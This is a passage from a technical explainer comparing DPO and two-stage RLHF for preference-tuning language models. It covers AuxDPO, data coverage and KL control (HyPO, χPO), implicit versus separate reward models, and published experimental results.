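A separate reward model can give each response its own score, so it recovers the true differences from any mix of comparisons that connects all three responses. RLHF then picks a θ of about −0.33, which best balances the average score against the KL penalty. DPO moves θ in the wrong direction once comparisons of A with C are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two comparisons. All three would be equally common if both responses in each pair were sampled independently from this reference policy, so DPO fails this way only if pairs are chosen another way. Developers often do this, for example by taking the best and worst of four responses.

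The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an extra number, δ, which the loss adds to its implicit reward. Without restrictions, these offsets could fit the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change RLHF's first step away from the reference policy. That step depends on the average, over the reference policy's responses, of the score times the gradient of the log-probability, so the offsets have to contribute zero to this average. In the example the gradients are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, and the condition becomes δ_A = δ_B. Offsets of 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C, together with βθ = −0.5, reproduce the true scores exactly:

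A: −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, B: 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, C: 0 + 0 = 0

So AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.25 whatever the mix of comparisons. RLHF's optimum is slightly further out because the theory is exact only in the limit of large β, where the policy stays close to the reference policy.

The theory also assumes more possible responses than parameters, which leaves many offsets that satisfy the condition. A dataset usually contains far fewer responses than a language model has parameters, so only offsets of zero are likely to satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. For large models, the researchers instead penalise violations batch by batch and keep the offsets from shrinking to zero, so their experiments test a looser method than the one in the theorem.

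The looser method, AuxDPO, still outperformed DPO. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 32.6% after DPO-Positive and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The researchers also measured how often the model gave the better of two responses the higher probability. On RewardBench 2, training on UltraFeedback improved this accuracy by 14% with DPO and 32% with AuxDPO, relative to the original model. None of these tests included two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO finds RLHF's policy.

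### Which model is the limited one

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) find that RLHF does better when the policy is limited, but DPO can do better when the reward model is limited. They assume perfect optimisation and unlimited data, and judge each policy by the RLHF objective, which is the average true score minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true scores | Reward model cannot |
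|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

If only the reward model is limited, its errors carry over into the second stage of RLHF, whereas DPO avoids them by fitting the policy directly. If both models are limited in the same way, so that the reward model can express the implicit rewards of the available policies and no others, the two methods give the same policy. The best reward model is then the implicit reward of DPO's policy, and that policy is optimal for that reward.

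Shi and colleagues also analyse online DPO, where the true judge labels new responses from the policy. This can beat both standard DPO and two-stage RLHF when the reward model and the policy share the same limits. But it cannot always make up for a policy that is too limited, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the RLHF objective.

A limited policy is probably the more common problem, because the policy has the harder function to learn. Suppose responses have two tokens and the score r is log 4 if the second token is "yes" and 0 otherwise, with β = 1. A reward model can compute this score from the last token alone. But if the reference policy continues with "yes" 90% of the time after one opening token and 10% of the time after another, the optimal policy also has to favor the first opening more than the reference policy does. The averages of exp(r/β) over the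 continuations are 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 = 3.7 and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the odds of the first opening over the second have to rise by a factor of 2.8. In general, the optimal probabilities at each token depend on the scores of the possible endings and how likely the reference policy is to produce them.

### Responses that the pairs leave out

Even a perfectly flexible policy can assign the wrong probabilities to responses that nobody compared. The DPO loss does not determine where probability goes when it leaves the compared responses, which also makes likelihood displacement possible. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study how much of the response space the data must cover to avoid this problem.

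Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy generates only the first two. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, their true scores are both 0, and β = 0.1, then the optimal policy is the reference policy. A policy that instead gives the first two responses probabilities of 0.452 each and the third 0.095 has the worst possible value under the RLHF objective, because it generates a response that the reference policy never does, which makes its KL divergence infinite. Comparisons of the first two responses can't reveal this problem. Their implicit rewards are both 0.1 × log(0.452/0.5) = −0.01, which is close to the true score of 0, and the difference between them is exactly right.

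Real networks never give a text a probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy gave the third response a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be about 1, and the harm would depend mostly on how bad that response was. Gopalan and colleagues also question whether DPO would return such a policy, since the counterexample shows only that an accurate fit allows it.

Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio between a policy's probability of a response and the reference policy's. If no available policy exceeds a ratio of C, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C times the root mean squared error of its implicit rewards. This bound is uninformative for long texts because C can be enormous. For example, if a policy always wrote one particular response, and the reference policy gave that response a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴¹, which is plausible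 for 420 tokens, the ratio would be 5 × 10⁴⁰.

DPO can fail even when C is small if the policy cannot express accurate implicit rewards. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the policy could not express them, and DPO made it worse even though the uniform reference policy kept every ratio at or below 3. This is consistent with the guarantee, which assumes that the implicit rewards are accurate.

RLHF needs less coverage because it keeps the policy near the reference policy. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The reference policy has no KL penalty and an average score of at least −R, so the policy that RLHF chooses must have an objective at least that high. Its average score is at most R, so

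R − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ −R, which gives KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

Only policies within this distance need coverage. The implicit reward has no such limit, since a log-probability can fall without end.

The two methods also differ in how they handle the KL divergence, which is an average over responses drawn from the current policy and so requires fresh samples to estimate. Reinforcement learning generates these samples throughout training, so if the policy starts to favour an unusual response, that response soon appears among them and is penalised. This requires no new labels. Offline DPO evaluates the policy only on stored responses, so it cannot detect a shift towards any others.

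Song and colleagues use this in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which combines the DPO loss on stored pairs with a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own unlabelled responses. This method needs no reward model. Yuan and colleagues use the name HyPO for an unrelated method.

### A stronger penalty

A policy can stay within a limit on KL divergence and still make a rare response far more likely than it is under the reference policy. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the bound above is 20. A policy that always writes one response with a reference probability of e^(−20), or about two in a billion, has a KL divergence of exactly 20. It meets the bound, yet it makes that response about 500 million times more likely. For this reason, Song and colleagues suspect that RLHF cannot have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

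*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) obtains a guarantee of this kind by adding a χ²-divergence penalty. The paper measures coverage by the average of π/π_ref over responses drawn from π, and the χ²-divergence is this average minus 1, up to a constant factor. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 1% to a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times. That response adds 0.01 × log(10,000) ≈ 0.09 to the KL divergence, but 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the χ²-divergence.

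χPO changes one line of DPO. DPO's score for a response is β log t, where t is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Adding half the χ²-divergence to the KL penalty changes the score to β(t + log t). At β = 0.1, if the loser's probability stayed the same as under the reference policy, a margin of 5 would require DPO to make the winner e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times more probable than under the reference policy. χPO would need a factor of only about 47.

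Huang and colleagues prove that the number of pairs χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy we want to match, not on the worst-covered policy. The policy χPO produces also cannot be much worse than the reference policy. They show that adding a supervised term to DPO, a common remedy for likelihood displacement, gives no such guarantee unless the set of policies meets a convexity condition that language models do not satisfy. A stronger penalty should matter most in long training runs. The SquaredPO experiments fit this, since extra passes through the data harmed χPO much less than DPO.

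### Implicit rewards and separate reward models

Even apart from data coverage, two models trained on the same pairs can score new responses differently. A separate reward model scores a whole response by taking the dot product of the network's final hidden vector and a trained vector. DPO's implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, relative to the reference policy. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same pairs and the same logistic loss.

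In their simplest test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four preferred answers that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, then tested the models on paraphrases. Separate reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrased answers to new prompts, the separate reward models were 100% accurate and the implicit rewards 1.9%. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the implicit rewards higher for paraphrases of rejected answers.

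Theory partly explains why the two methods can give different policies. If responses are one token long and the network's hidden vectors stay fixed, training with the DPO loss changes only the output vectors of tokens that appear in the pairs. The difference in implicit reward between two unseen tokens stays at zero, so accuracy on them stays at 50%. A separate reward model can do better because similar answers tend to have similar hidden vectors, whatever words they use. In longer responses, raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of others that fit the same place, so making "Yes, I agree" more probable can make "Sure, that's right" less probable, even though the two mean the same.

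Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation, that an implicit reward requires learning to write good responses while a separate reward model only has to recognise them. They tested it with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time and the separate reward model 98.0%, even though the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a correct route.

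They also prove that, in general, a policy can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so a total probability that starts at 10⁻²⁰ need not rise above about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The differences were smaller with ordinary preference data. The experiments used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. Separate reward models were usually more accurate than implicit rewards, both on the original test pairs and after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, implicit rewards were at least as accurate. Separate reward models therefore generalise better across wording but not across subjects. That may be enough to help RLHF, since a policy in training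 mostly produces new wordings of familiar kinds of answer.

### Why a detour through a reward model can help

In information-theoretic terms, two-stage RLHF should have no advantage over DPO. The reward model is trained only on the preference pairs, so the labels it gives to new responses add no information about the judge. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same scores and optimisation is exact. They then ask why two-stage methods so often perform better anyway.

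The proposed explanation is that the true scores are often simpler than the best policy, as in the two-token example, and that networks need less data to learn simple functions. The first stage of RLHF finds a simple scoring function that fits the pairs, and the second considers only policies that are optimal for that function. DPO searches among all policies, most of which are not optimal for any simple score, so it needs more data to find a good one. If this is right, the advantage of two-stage RLHF should disappear with unlimited data, or on tasks where the best policy is as simple as the score.

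Shi and colleagues prove the difference in a two-token task where the score depends on only k of d features but the best policy depends on all of them. With n pairs, the squared error of the reward model can shrink like k log(d)/n, while DPO's cannot shrink faster than d/n. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, ignoring constants, the reward model needs about 14 times fewer pairs. The advantage is smaller in more realistic conditions. They cite a measurement that a good reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of its features, and with 5% of 4,096 features, the same formula gives a factor of only 2.4. The faster rate also requires an estimator designed for sparse scores that searches for the relevant features, which ordinary reward-model training does not do.

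The Hamiltonian cycle test does not fit this account well. Finding a cycle is much harder than checking one, so a separate reward model should have learned the task more easily, but the implicit reward was slightly more accurate. Perhaps the training set was large enough to hide the difference. Experiments that vary the task give better evidence.

### Comparisons of trained policies

In the most recent comparison, a side experiment in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), online DPO improved instruction following about as much as reinforcement learning did, while offline DPO did not improve it. Training on the policy's fresh responses therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of algorithm. This supports coverage as the cause, although feedback on new responses can also add information that the stored pairs lack.

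Shi and colleagues tested their table of cases with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true score. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was limited and the reward model was the classifier itself. Online DPO did better when the reward model was limited, whether or not the policy was. The experiment supports the policy-class explanation, but it imposed the limits deliberately, so it does not show how often they occur in ordinary training.

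In a separate test, they trained DPO and reward models on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The reward models did better when data were scarce, which supports the explanation based on generalisation.

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training on Pythia models that summarised Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both methods so that the optimiser could not explain the result. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that a reward model scored highest and lowest became a new preference pair. The reward model was trained on the same human preferences as offline DPO. Online DPO's win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed about the same when they trained both methods on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with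 offline DPO, without any new human labels.

They then tried to rule out other explanations:

- A second pass of offline DPO did not close the gap, so extra training steps were not the reason.
- Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed its win rate, so the benefit did not come from having more machine-labelled pairs.
- Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit rewards did, and were better at picking the best of many new summaries.
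- Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that the score for this task is fairly simple.

In two further tests, the policy was about as simple as the scoring function. When summaries could have only two words, online DPO improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. When the score was ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one, online DPO gave no improvement. Scoring by ROUGE-L requires the human-written summary, and a policy with that summary could write it out.

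Swamy and colleagues conclude that simple scores explain the gap best, but some of their results fit coverage as well. They argue that coverage cannot fully explain the gap because both methods used the same penalty for leaving the reference policy. But the DPO loss applies that penalty only to the responses in its pairs, and online DPO had pairs from the policy itself. When the researchers replaced the human preference data with pairs written by the starting policy and labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO from that policy did only about as well as offline DPO, as coverage would predict once the offline pairs matched the policy. Two-word summaries are also easier to cover. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain by coverage. Those pairs also came from the policy, yet a further round of online DPO did not help, although it had helped under GPT-4o's labels.

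The experiments by Song and colleagues directly estimate the benefit of better control of the KL divergence. They also trained Pythia on Reddit summaries, with three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

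Unlabelled samples from the policy thus added 4 to 6 points. When Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below published results for PPO, so coverage probably explains only part of the gap.

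In 2024 studies led by Xu and by Ivison, PPO beat DPO when PPO had a perfect or good reward signal. Shi and colleagues cite these results as support for the case of an accurate reward model and a limited policy. The studies do not isolate that cause, because a perfect reward signal also provides accurate scores for PPO's new responses, which DPO does not receive.

Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original film review experiment to a weak reward model. That cannot be the full explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the sentiment classifier's own scores as rewards.
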